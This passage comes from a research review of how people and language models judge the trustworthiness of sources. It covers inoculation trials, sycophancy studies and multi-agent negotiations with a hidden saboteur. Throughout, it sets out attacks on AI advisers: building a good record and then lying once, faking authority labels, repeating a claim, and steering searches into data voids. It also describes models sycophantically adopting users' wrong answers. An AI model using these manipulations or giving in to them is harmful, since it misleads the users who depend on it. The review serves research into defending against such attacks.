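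The findings on education conflict. In the exam-question study, people with postgraduate degrees showed a larger gap between right and wrong answers than people who had only finished high school. Among users of compromised agents, people with postgraduate degrees detected fewer attacks than everyone else (4.64% against 10.68%). Knowing the answer to an exam question is probably a different skill from noticing that somebody has tampered with an agent.

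### From one session to daily use

The participants dealt only briefly with the AI systems that deceived them, while someone who uses an assistant every day sees a much longer record of its answers. By the plain count, an adviser that has been right in 75% of its first ten answers has a score of 0.71, and five known lies in a row would lower it to 0.50. For an assistant that has been right 190 times out of 200, the same five lies would lower the score only from 0.95 to 0.92.

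People may not give much weight to a source's older successes. The neural network that best predicted the trivia players' trust used only the previous five rounds, which suggests that recent answers mattered most. But the game lasted only 25 rounds, too few to show how much a year of good advice would help an attacker.

Musaffar and colleagues think the harm could be worse where people get less feedback, but they expect their attack to be largely ineffective in the real world, partly because it needs accurate information about who was right. An attacker would know which of its own answers were lies, but would find it harder to learn which lies users had discovered and how accurate the users' other advisers had been.

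The exam-question study gives some idea of how trust changes when nobody marks the answers. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues count ratings of 3 or below as detected attacks. Trust was much lower after long runs of these ratings, but people who distrust everything would produce most of those runs. After the session, 62% of participants rated their general trust in AI the same as before, 24% rated it lower and 14% rated it higher.

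Experience may offer some protection. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points for each standard deviation of use. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of frequent use, but people who reported bad experiences with AI, or were unsure whether they had had any, detected attacks almost twice as often as those who reported none (9.52% against 5.04%). Because these figures compare different people at one time, they can't establish whether experience makes users more discerning. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and check whether they still believed the AI when it was right.

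## Experiments on whether critical evaluation protects people

People can evaluate a claim critically by looking for signs of manipulation, thinking it through or looking it up. Researchers have tried to encourage all three, usually testing the results by asking people to rate news headlines. The test needs to include true headlines as well as false ones, because otherwise someone who disbelieves all news would get a perfect score. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies with 85,373 participants but measured belief only in misleading content, so its results don't show whether people judged content better or just became more skeptical in general.

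### Learning the manipulator's techniques

Pilditch and colleagues simulated a kind of training called psychological inoculation. Its best-known version is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player poses as a creator of fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, learning six techniques, such as emotional language and impersonation. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers misinformation about COVID-19.

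Early trials found that players trusted false headlines less after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers to see how players rated true headlines as well. Their measures of discrimination and caution serve the same purposes as d′ and c but suit ratings on a seven-point scale. Discrimination is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Caution runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people lean towards calling headlines false. The table covers the experiments with a control group, whose members played Tetris or no game.

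| Experiment | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, control | Caution, players | Caution, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 198 people | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, 118 people | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Bad News, 110 people | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| Go Viral!, 386 people | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

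Players became more cautious in every experiment, while their discrimination hardly changed. It did rise significantly among the Go Viral! players, but it also rose in their control group, perhaps because taking the test twice gave people practice.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that four teams of Canadian students repeated one of the Bad News experiments with 353 participants and eight true tweets instead of three. The game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51, and it did not improve participants' ability to tell them apart.

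### Why the later reviews disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation made people more sceptical overall and no better at telling the two apart.

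The studies may disagree partly because the effect is too small for most single experiments to detect. In the eight groups of players that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reported on, discrimination rose by an average of 0.02 and did not fall in any group, while it barely changed in the control groups. This pattern is consistent with a small but real benefit, which an analysis of 37,025 people could detect.

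The unfavourable review had much less evidence about inoculation than its total number of participants suggests. Most of them were in control groups or had received something else, such as media literacy training. Only 729 people in its main analysis and 2,711 in its extended analysis had received inoculation alone. The researchers also excluded participants who had chosen the midpoint of a scale with an odd number of points, such as the seven-point scale in the Bad News trials. Undecided people may be the people a warning affects most.

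The choice of headlines matters too. In the largest Bad News trial, discrimination improved from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players. However, the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the two true ones came from major news events. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that players already gave the true headlines close to the top rating. If the game only made players doubt whatever they hadn't heard before, they would rate the invented headlines lower but not the famous ones. They would then seem more discriminating, even though they would also doubt an unfamiliar true story.

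A trial with 1,002 people in India found a larger improvement, of 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar trial with 150 Indian participants in May 2024 and swapped the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or caution, though 150 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

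The psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 33 experiments in the favourable review all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are too easy to spot, adding more participants won't remove it. Stafford still thinks the review makes it more likely that inoculation works.

Inoculation probably makes people slightly better at recognising content written in a manipulative style. Whether that helps them tell true claims from false ones depends on how often falsehoods are written that way. An attacker who has read the studies of deceptive AI explanations would write in a neutral tone and add citations.

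Practice with feedback may limit the side effects. In one trial with 2,558 people, which Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, Bad News raised caution by 0.35 standard deviations on its own, but by only 0.16 with added feedback exercises. The gain in discrimination was tiny, at 0.06.

### From the laboratory to the feed

The newest field trial can't settle whether critical evaluation protects people. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed young Instagram users in Britain a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. They later asked users to identify the technique used in a made-up headline. About 60% of those who had seen the video recognised it, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, although the people tested were probably different.

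The only test item was a manipulative headline, so somebody who had learned to see emotional manipulation everywhere would also have answered correctly. The groups weren't properly randomised because Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow it, and users counted as treated only if they watched at least half the video. Only about 1% of the users the researchers targeted answered the poll.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a message can be emotional without being misleading. An honest report that a heater can catch fire is frightening, and a reader who has learned to distrust frightening messages may ignore it.

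People scrolling through a feed also have no quiz to remind them to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training worked in a feed and found that its effect was limited, as the title indicates.

Few of these trials provide much evidence about trust in particular sources. One exception is *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024), which found that a game made people less susceptible to falsehoods even from publishers on their own political side. But training people to notice manipulative language may do little against a trust-building attack, which doesn't need such language because readers believe a site based on its good record.

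### Warnings, tips and fact-checks

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found much the same for interventions already in wide use. They showed realistic social media posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts contained a fact-check, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and several false claims. Nearly all the interventions lowered belief in the true claims as well as the false ones. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

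The researchers had also designed gentler versions, but these had the same side effect. One was a fact-check that focused on the claim instead of blaming the person who made it, and the other was a set of tips that taught people to recognise political bias instead of fakes.

When people's belief in both true and false claims falls, their ability to tell the two apart may also have changed. If belief in false claims fell further, people may have become somewhat better judges as well as more sceptical. They could still end up worse informed, because true news is far more common than false news and most of their new doubts would be about true stories.

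The warnings that helped people spot compromised AI agents may also have made them suspicious of everything. That study couldn't detect this effect because every task contained an attack.

Financial incentives worked better. According to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, they improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones without making them stricter, which suggests that people usually judge headlines less carefully than they could. Someone about to buy a heater already has a reason to read carefully, so headline experiments may underestimate that person's judgment.

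### People who think analytically

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, asked which people are better at telling true news from false. They pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 participants in 31 American experiments. On average, participants accepted about 69% of true headlines and 33% of false ones.

Participants who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, the study's measure of analytical thinking, discriminated better between true and false headlines (the coefficient was 0.66, and average discrimination was 1.19). They also leaned more towards calling headlines false, by 0.19. If these figures are changes in d′ and c, the formulas given earlier imply that z(H) rises by 0.14 and z(F) falls by 0.52. Analytical people would then accept slightly more true headlines and far fewer false ones, as they should if critical evaluation protects them.

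This is a correlation, however, and analytical people may also know more about the news, so telling somebody to think harder might not have the same effect. The test also did not predict who would resist an AI system's deceptive explanations in the experiment by Danry and colleagues. Careful readers of a headline have little to go on besides what they already know, but a deceptive explanation also gives them reasons for the wrong answer.

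Analytical thinking offers even less protection when a falsehood suits the reader's politics. Participants more readily accepted headlines that favoured their own side, whether true or false, and this tendency was stronger among more analytical participants. They may use their skill to justify believing what they want to believe. An attacker can exploit this by choosing falsehoods that suit the audience's politics.

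Education made no clear difference to how well participants told true headlines from false ones. More educated participants were slightly more willing to accept both kinds, which may help explain why the studies of AI advice disagreed about whether education protects people.

### Looking things up

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online, which is common advice for anyone who doubts a news story, can make people more likely to believe misinformation. In the first study, 3,006 Americans rated popular articles within 48 hours of publication, and six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Encouraging people to search raised the share who thought a false or misleading article was true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%.

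In the second study, participants rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed their answer to false. Searching had about as large an effect when new participants searched three to six months later, after fact-checkers had time to respond, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

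In the fifth study, the researchers recorded the Google results that participants saw. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except unreliable sources. Low-quality publishers can steer readers into a data void by repeating a distinctive phrase, so that anyone who searches for it finds more unreliable information.

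The owner of the review site could also do this by inventing a memorable name for the rival heater's supposed fault and using it on a few other sites he controls. A customer who checked the story would find what looked like independent confirmation, and would make the same mistake as the assistant that counted three sites with one owner as three separate sources.

Searching also raised belief in true articles by a similar amount, though the gain was consistent only for articles from low-quality sources, not mainstream ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people more ready to believe in general, whereas warnings made them less ready.

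Results can differ when searches find better information. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them slightly less credible after searching online. The study compared the same people's judgments before and after searching, so some of the change could have come just from reconsidering the videos.

In lateral reading, readers leave an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about the organisation behind it, as professional fact-checkers do. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six lessons in the method in an American school district. The 499 students evaluated real websites, and those who had taken the lessons improved significantly at judging credibility. The study used a matched control group instead of random assignment, so differences between classes may have contributed to the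 improvement.

An attacker may find it harder to plant a good reputation for a new website than to plant support for a single claim, which would make lateral reading safer than an ordinary search. Lateral reading is less promising against a trust-building attack, because anyone who looked up the review site after its nine true claims would find that it had an excellent record.

### When falsehoods are rare

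Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argue that most efforts against misinformation have the wrong target. If people seldom encounter falsehoods, helping them trust reliable sources will do more good than teaching them to distrust unreliable ones.

In the second study of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted 66% of true items and 24% of false ones. At those rates, someone who read 100 claims, 95 of them true, would wrongly reject about 32 true claims and wrongly accept about one false one. Rejecting every false claim would prevent about one mistake, while accepting 68% of true claims instead of 66% would prevent nearly two.

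Pfänder and Altay (2025) provide some support for this in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. Across 67 experimental articles, they found that people reject true news more often than they accept false news, so people have more room to improve at judging true news. Sultan and colleagues found almost no such difference in their American experiments, so the pattern may depend on the headlines and the country.

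The argument assumes that people can learn to trust reliable sources in particular. If an intervention only makes them more trusting in general, they will accept more falsehoods too. The table uses the same starting acceptance rates and shows the number of mistakes per 100 claims when the threshold for belief moves by 0.3 in either direction and d′ stays the same. In the first case, 5 of the claims are false, and in the second, an attacker has made 80 of them false.

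| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Mistakes, 5 false | Mistakes, 80 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 66% | 24% | 34 | 26 |
| More trusting | 76% | 34% | 24 | 32 |
| More sceptical | 54% | 16% | 44 | 22 |

Greater trust, even indiscriminate trust, helps readers when most claims are true, but scepticism helps more when an attacker supplies most of what they see. With these rates, scepticism becomes the better approach when about half the claims are false.

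Even if 95% of the news a person reads is true, most of the results for one search may be false, as in a data void. Attackers have an advantage there. Perfors (2025), in *Information and Misinformation*, notes that false hypotheses far outnumber true ones, and that most patterns of evidence fit several of them. Large numbers of fake accounts can also drown out accurate information and create a false impression of consensus.

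The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If 95 of every 100 claims are true, lowering acceptance of false claims by one percentage point does as much good as raising acceptance of true claims by one point only if believing a false claim is 19 times as harmful as failing to believe a true one. That may be so for a scam message that empties someone's bank account, but it is unlikely for most news.

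Answers from AI assistants fall somewhere between these cases. Stafford cites BBC-led research in which 20% of assistants' answers about the news had major accuracy problems, though newer models may do better. If 20% of claims were false, the more trusting reader in the table would still make fewer mistakes than the others. But that reader's overall accuracy would matter little to an attacker who could choose the one answer in 100 that the reader relied on for an expensive purchase.

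## Tests of how language models assign and revise trust in sources

A language model can base its trust in a source on three kinds of information. During training, it may have learned to associate the source's name or type with good or bad information. Its input may contain a label for the source, such as "expert", or a statement about it, such as "correct 90% of the time". The input may also include a record of the source's earlier claims, which the model can compare with outcomes or with its own beliefs. The review site's owner could try to exploit any of these by borrowing a familiar name, describing his site as authoritative, or building a good record.

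### Trust learned in training

Training gives models initial trust in sources they know by name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested 12 models from six providers and found that they favoured particular news outlets, academic journals and shopping sites. When the models selected real news stories, the source influenced their choices more than the content did.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found similar preferences in 12 agent models that searched for items on a user's behalf. Even when two items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, each model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Hiding the source weakened these preferences. Putting a preferred site's name on an item made models choose it more often, so a dishonest seller could gain from a false label alone.

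Missing information seems to be one cause of the preference. When an item's description left out a detail, models relied on preconceptions about the site, and supplying the detail reduced the preference. Initial trust should work this way, since it matters most when there is little other information. However, this also means that an attacker who uses a respected source's name benefits from leaving out details.

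*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models can judge a source's authority, which is different from favouring the source. It asked five fairly small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to score web domains for authority, and compared their scores with PageRank, which rates a site by the links it receives from other well-linked sites. When Qwen3 32B was given only a list of domain names, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with PageRank, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it was also given text from each site, the correlation fell to 0.63. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.66 to 0.27.

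Attackers can control a page's text more easily than anything else about the page, so a model may do better to judge the site before reading the text. In another test, with 120 yes-or-no questions, filtering search results by the models' authority scores made the answers more accurate. But PageRank measures prominence, so it would rank an attacker who bought an old, well-linked domain above a new honest site.

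### Repetition can outweigh the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters treat different types of source. They invented the sources so that the models would not have seen the names before. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality, and had to choose between them. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

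Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All of them preferred a fact with a named source to one without. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and an attacker can buy followers.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When two social media users each supplied the same table and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, all 13 models preferred the users' table, an average shift of about 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when a single user's table appeared twice. But when the researchers named both users above one copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency's table.

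The models therefore responded almost entirely to the repetition of the text. A receiver should give weight to a second independent source but none to a second copy. The Bovens–Hartmann receiver similarly gives too much weight to repetition.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government agency's claim over an unattributed one.

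These models chose an answer without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were identical. A search system could delete exact copies, but an attacker would reword them. The experiment doesn't show how much influence reworded copies would have.

### Labels and stated accuracy

A short label can give an unknown source a reputation. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered. The group was right half the time. When told that nine experts had given the wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave the same answer 37% of the time, compared with 16% when the nine were other language models. Some of these matches were the models' own mistakes, since they got about 11% of the questions wrong without any advice. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

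In a second experiment, four older or smaller models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received opposite answers from one human and one other language model. They changed their own answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. On the reading questions, 91% of the changed answers moved towards the human when the prompt called that person an expert, compared with 40% when it said "friend". When the human was a friend, the changed answers more often moved towards the other language model. Across all the questions, the expert label multiplied the odds of moving towards the human by 14.45. This figure compares experts with friends, so it does not show that models prefer people to other models.

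Giving experts more weight is reasonable, and the models had no way to detect that these experts were guessing because each question was presented separately. But the only sign of expertise was a word in the prompt, which an attacker can also write.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models chose that answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, and far more often when the endorsement came from an expert or a textbook than when the user offered it as a personal belief. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed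 their answer usually switched to the professor's.

Researchers often attribute sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's mistakes, to a habit of seeking approval. These results suggest that models also treat the user's statement as evidence. In another test, the user's false belief shifted the models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would.

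The models gave great weight to an answer returned by a lookup tool, and most gave nearly as much weight to a user who merely said the tool had returned it. An attacker may therefore gain much of a trusted tool's influence by claiming to quote it.

Models differ widely in how they respond to a source's stated accuracy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a wrong suggestion misled them. When the source's stated accuracy was raised from 20% to 90%, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude, while GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little. Gemma's steep rise isn't necessarily a fault, because a source that is right 90% of the time is worth following, and the model had no way to check whether the stated accuracy was true.

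Very low stated accuracies make a clearer test. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and an answer from a source that is never right must be wrong. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models from the Gemma and Qwen families still moved substantially towards the source's answer in both cases. People made a similar mistake with the one-star slot-machine agent. An attacker with a terrible reputation may therefore still be able to influence both models and people.

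### The cost of yielding less

If models follow users and other sources for similar reasons, making them resist users may also make them ignore good information. Shapira and colleagues tested this by presenting a model with claims about questions it had already answered. Half the claims supported a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly, and the other half supported the right answer to a question it had answered wrongly.

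| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also accepted far fewer claims from experts, textbooks and tools, including corrections it needed. The formulas for discrimination (d′) and bias (c) can separate its caution from its judgment if credible sources stand in for true claims and users for false ones. c is +0.71 for Opus 5 and −1.41 for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 was much more reluctant to change its answer. d′ is about 0.2 for Opus 5 and about 1.3 for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between strong and weak sources, although the estimate is rough because 98% is close to the maximum.

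Half the claims were true, so a model that accepted true and false claims equally often would finish with about half its answers right, however many it accepted. The percentages therefore do not show which model ended up better informed.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy had the same side effect. When Shapira and colleagues gave the models instructions that warned only about deferring to users, the models deferred less to users but also became less willing to accept claims from credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the four newer models. A developer who measured only how often a model gave in to users would record an improvement and miss the side effect.

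The researchers also looked for a cause of sycophancy inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set those weights to zero. Both models then gave in to users less often and still did about as well on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. When they repeated the original search with new examples, the overlap was 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to share only part of their mechanism. Nobody has shown that the same is true of larger models.

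### Learning from a record

A good record is harder to fake than a label, but it helps only if the model uses it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small models (3 billion parameters each) to answer maths and coding questions with help from two advisers. One adviser was always right and the other always wrong, and the model could see their answers from five earlier rounds. To test whether the models relied on this record, the researchers swapped the advisers in the final round, so the one with the good record was wrong. A model that relied on the record would follow that adviser and do much worse.

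The swap made little difference. When the advisers showed their reasoning, the models got 84% to 87% of questions right before the swap and 81% to 89% after it. The models judged the answers they were given and learned very little from the record. Their accuracy dropped to between 20% and 49% when both advisers were wrong, so they still depended heavily on the advisers.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages to force models to use the record. In the first stage, the model sees only the earlier rounds and summarises how reliable each adviser is. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the advisers' answers, but not the earlier rounds. The researchers also trained the smaller models by rewarding them for naming the most reliable adviser.

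A model that learns to rely on an adviser's good record becomes open to a trust-building attack. The researchers repeated the swap test on models using the two-stage method, this time with four advisers, one always right and three that gave plausible wrong answers. In the swapped condition, the trusted adviser gave five right answers and then a wrong one, which amounts to a 5G-1B attack. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions when the advisers gave answers without reasoning.

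| Model | No advisers | Advisers but no record | Two-stage method | Two-stage method after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The method helped every model while the advisers stayed consistent. After the swap, every model did worse than with no advisers, although GPT-5-mini did worse by only one answer out of 90. On a harder set of 40 science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97.5% to 35%.

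Zhou and colleagues treat these drops as evidence that the method works, because the drops show that the models use the record. They also acknowledge that a trusted adviser may later fail or become compromised. Averaged over many questions, Gemini 3 Flash would still do better with the method than without a record unless the trusted adviser misled it about 43% of the time. But an attacker may need to mislead the model only once, on a question the attacker chooses.

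The swap may overstate the damage from an ordinary trust-building attack, because it also had an adviser with a bad record give the right answer. That gave the models a reason to reject the truth as well as a reason to accept the falsehood. The test ended after one wrong answer, so it doesn't show how quickly the models would have recovered.

GPT-5-mini lost less than Gemini 3 Flash but had also gained less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini was better at checking answers itself. That would protect it on exam questions but help much less with a claim it cannot check, such as that a rival's heater is faulty.

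Other researchers have considered trust-building attacks on AI agents. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes a defence for groups of agents that filters each message and records each agent's violations. The paper argues that this would expose an agent that behaves well at first and attacks later, but it doesn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. If the filter misses a falsehood that looks like ordinary information, the record will contain no violation. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies the case closest to the review site, in which an outside website earns a coding agent's trust by giving it real help and then exploits that trust.

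### Agreement, outcomes and trust

Zhou and colleagues showed their models the advisers' earlier answers but not the correct answers, so the models had to judge the advisers' answers by their own knowledge, which is belief-based updating. On the science questions, the larger models still named the reliable adviser at least 85% of the time. Qwen3 4B and 8B did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

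Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how a language model's trust in a speaker changes when the speaker agrees or disagrees with it. They asked the model for its opinion on an uncontroversial topic and showed it some of the speaker's earlier statements. The speaker then strongly agreed or disagreed with the model. The researchers asked the model how likely the speaker's judgment was to be sound, both before and after this new statement.

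The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian rule in which agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it. The rule predicted the direction of 86% of the 712 changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured changes. They scaled the predictions to fit the data, so the test concerns the pattern of the changes more than their size.

Under this rule, trust changes most when a trusted speaker disagrees or a distrusted one agrees. When the receiver's opinion conflicts with its trust in the speaker, the less certain of the two changes more. An attacker could exploit this by agreeing with the model on subjects where it is confident, then lying about one where it is unsure.

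Models can also learn from outcomes. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model received reports about a hidden chip and saw the chip after each one. The reliability it assigned to the reporters rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew. A warning that the reports were not always accurate was less useful. After the warning, the model often stopped assessing the reporter at all, and when it did assess one, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77.

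In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested three large models from the Qwen and Llama families on a scenario in which reported rewards suddenly change, either because the rewards themselves have changed or because the reporter has become corrupt. He gave the models an independent check of one round, which settled the question. They were better at recognising a corrupt reporter than at recognising that an honest one was reporting a real change. The finding is tentative because his preregistered rules discount three of his four main figures. If it holds, an attacker could discredit an honest source by drawing attention to its surprising reports, and evidence in the source's favour might not repair the damage.

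### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

A model can judge a source correctly and still fail to use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that earlier work separates this failure from misjudging the source. Researchers can look for it by comparing what models say about sources with what they do, which is why *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) compares explicit and implicit measures of trust. Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one type of source but had favoured the other when choosing between conflicting facts.

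Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a damaging version of this gap in negotiations. In each game, five agents negotiated a project over up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent was secretly trying to prevent any agreement. The same agents played 20 games, and after each one they scored how far they trusted one another and carried only those scores into the next. Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, so the saboteur could never block it alone.

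The researchers compared three ways of scoring trust. In the first, agents counted good and bad behaviour, and a version of the Beta formula converted the counts into a trust score. In the second, agents followed a fixed list of criteria, and in the third they chose their own criteria. By the fifth game of the main version, agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The Beta method was the most dependable, with a rate above 89% in every condition.

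But having these scores alone did not significantly raise the number of agreements. The next table shows the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in a version of the game with one hard bargainer and three more flexible agents. Without trust scores, its agents reached agreement in 45.5% of games.

| How agents scored trust | Agreements with scores only | Agreements with the same scores and advice on using them |
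|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Their own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The advice explained how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes. It helped much less when the scores weren't meaningful. Agreement reached only 49% when the researchers gave every agent a trust score of 0.5, and 55.5% when the scores were random. In the version with two hard bargainers, the gains from advice were smaller and could have been due to chance.

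Many negotiations failed because an honest hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected an acceptable deal. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise that the saboteur's predictable "no" made its own vote decisive. It held out for a better offer or assumed that the deal would fail anyway.

The benefit of advice also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok 4.1 Fast agents when agents chose their own criteria, but advice did not significantly change how often the Gemini agents reached agreement in the main version. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two older models because DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini already reached agreement in more than 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Models without step-by-step reasoning often accepted deals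 that were bad for them.

Advice that helps agents act on trust would also make undeserved trust more valuable to an attacker. When Grok's agents received the advice, they accepted more offers from agents they trusted. Agents that chose their own criteria judged one another mainly by consistency and willingness to compromise, and gave obstruction almost no weight. A saboteur could therefore score well by compromising on minor projects before blocking an important one. Sarker and colleagues leave tests of such adaptive saboteurs to future work.

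## Tests of whether critical evaluation protects language models

To test whether a model can resist misleading objections and still accept valid corrections, researchers have to apply the same pressure when the user is right as when the user is wrong. Basta and colleagues did this with seven models in October 2026.

### The same pressure from right and wrong users

The researchers first gave each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, science, computing and mathematics, and asked each question four times. They kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer every time, then chose up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then objected to the model's answer, proposing a wrong answer where the model had been right and the right answer where it had been wrong.

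The user's wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong. In some conversations, the user simply disagreed more and more forcefully. In others, the user claimed expertise, repeated one sentence up to five times, or cited a textbook without reporting what it said. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

When users only asked them to double-check, models dropped 0% to 21% of their right answers and 3% to 40% of their wrong ones. Every kind of pressure changed more answers. The table shows how often each model gave in to users who were wrong and to users who were right.

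| Model | Disagreement: wrong user | Disagreement: right user | d′ | Textbook: wrong user | Textbook: right user | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
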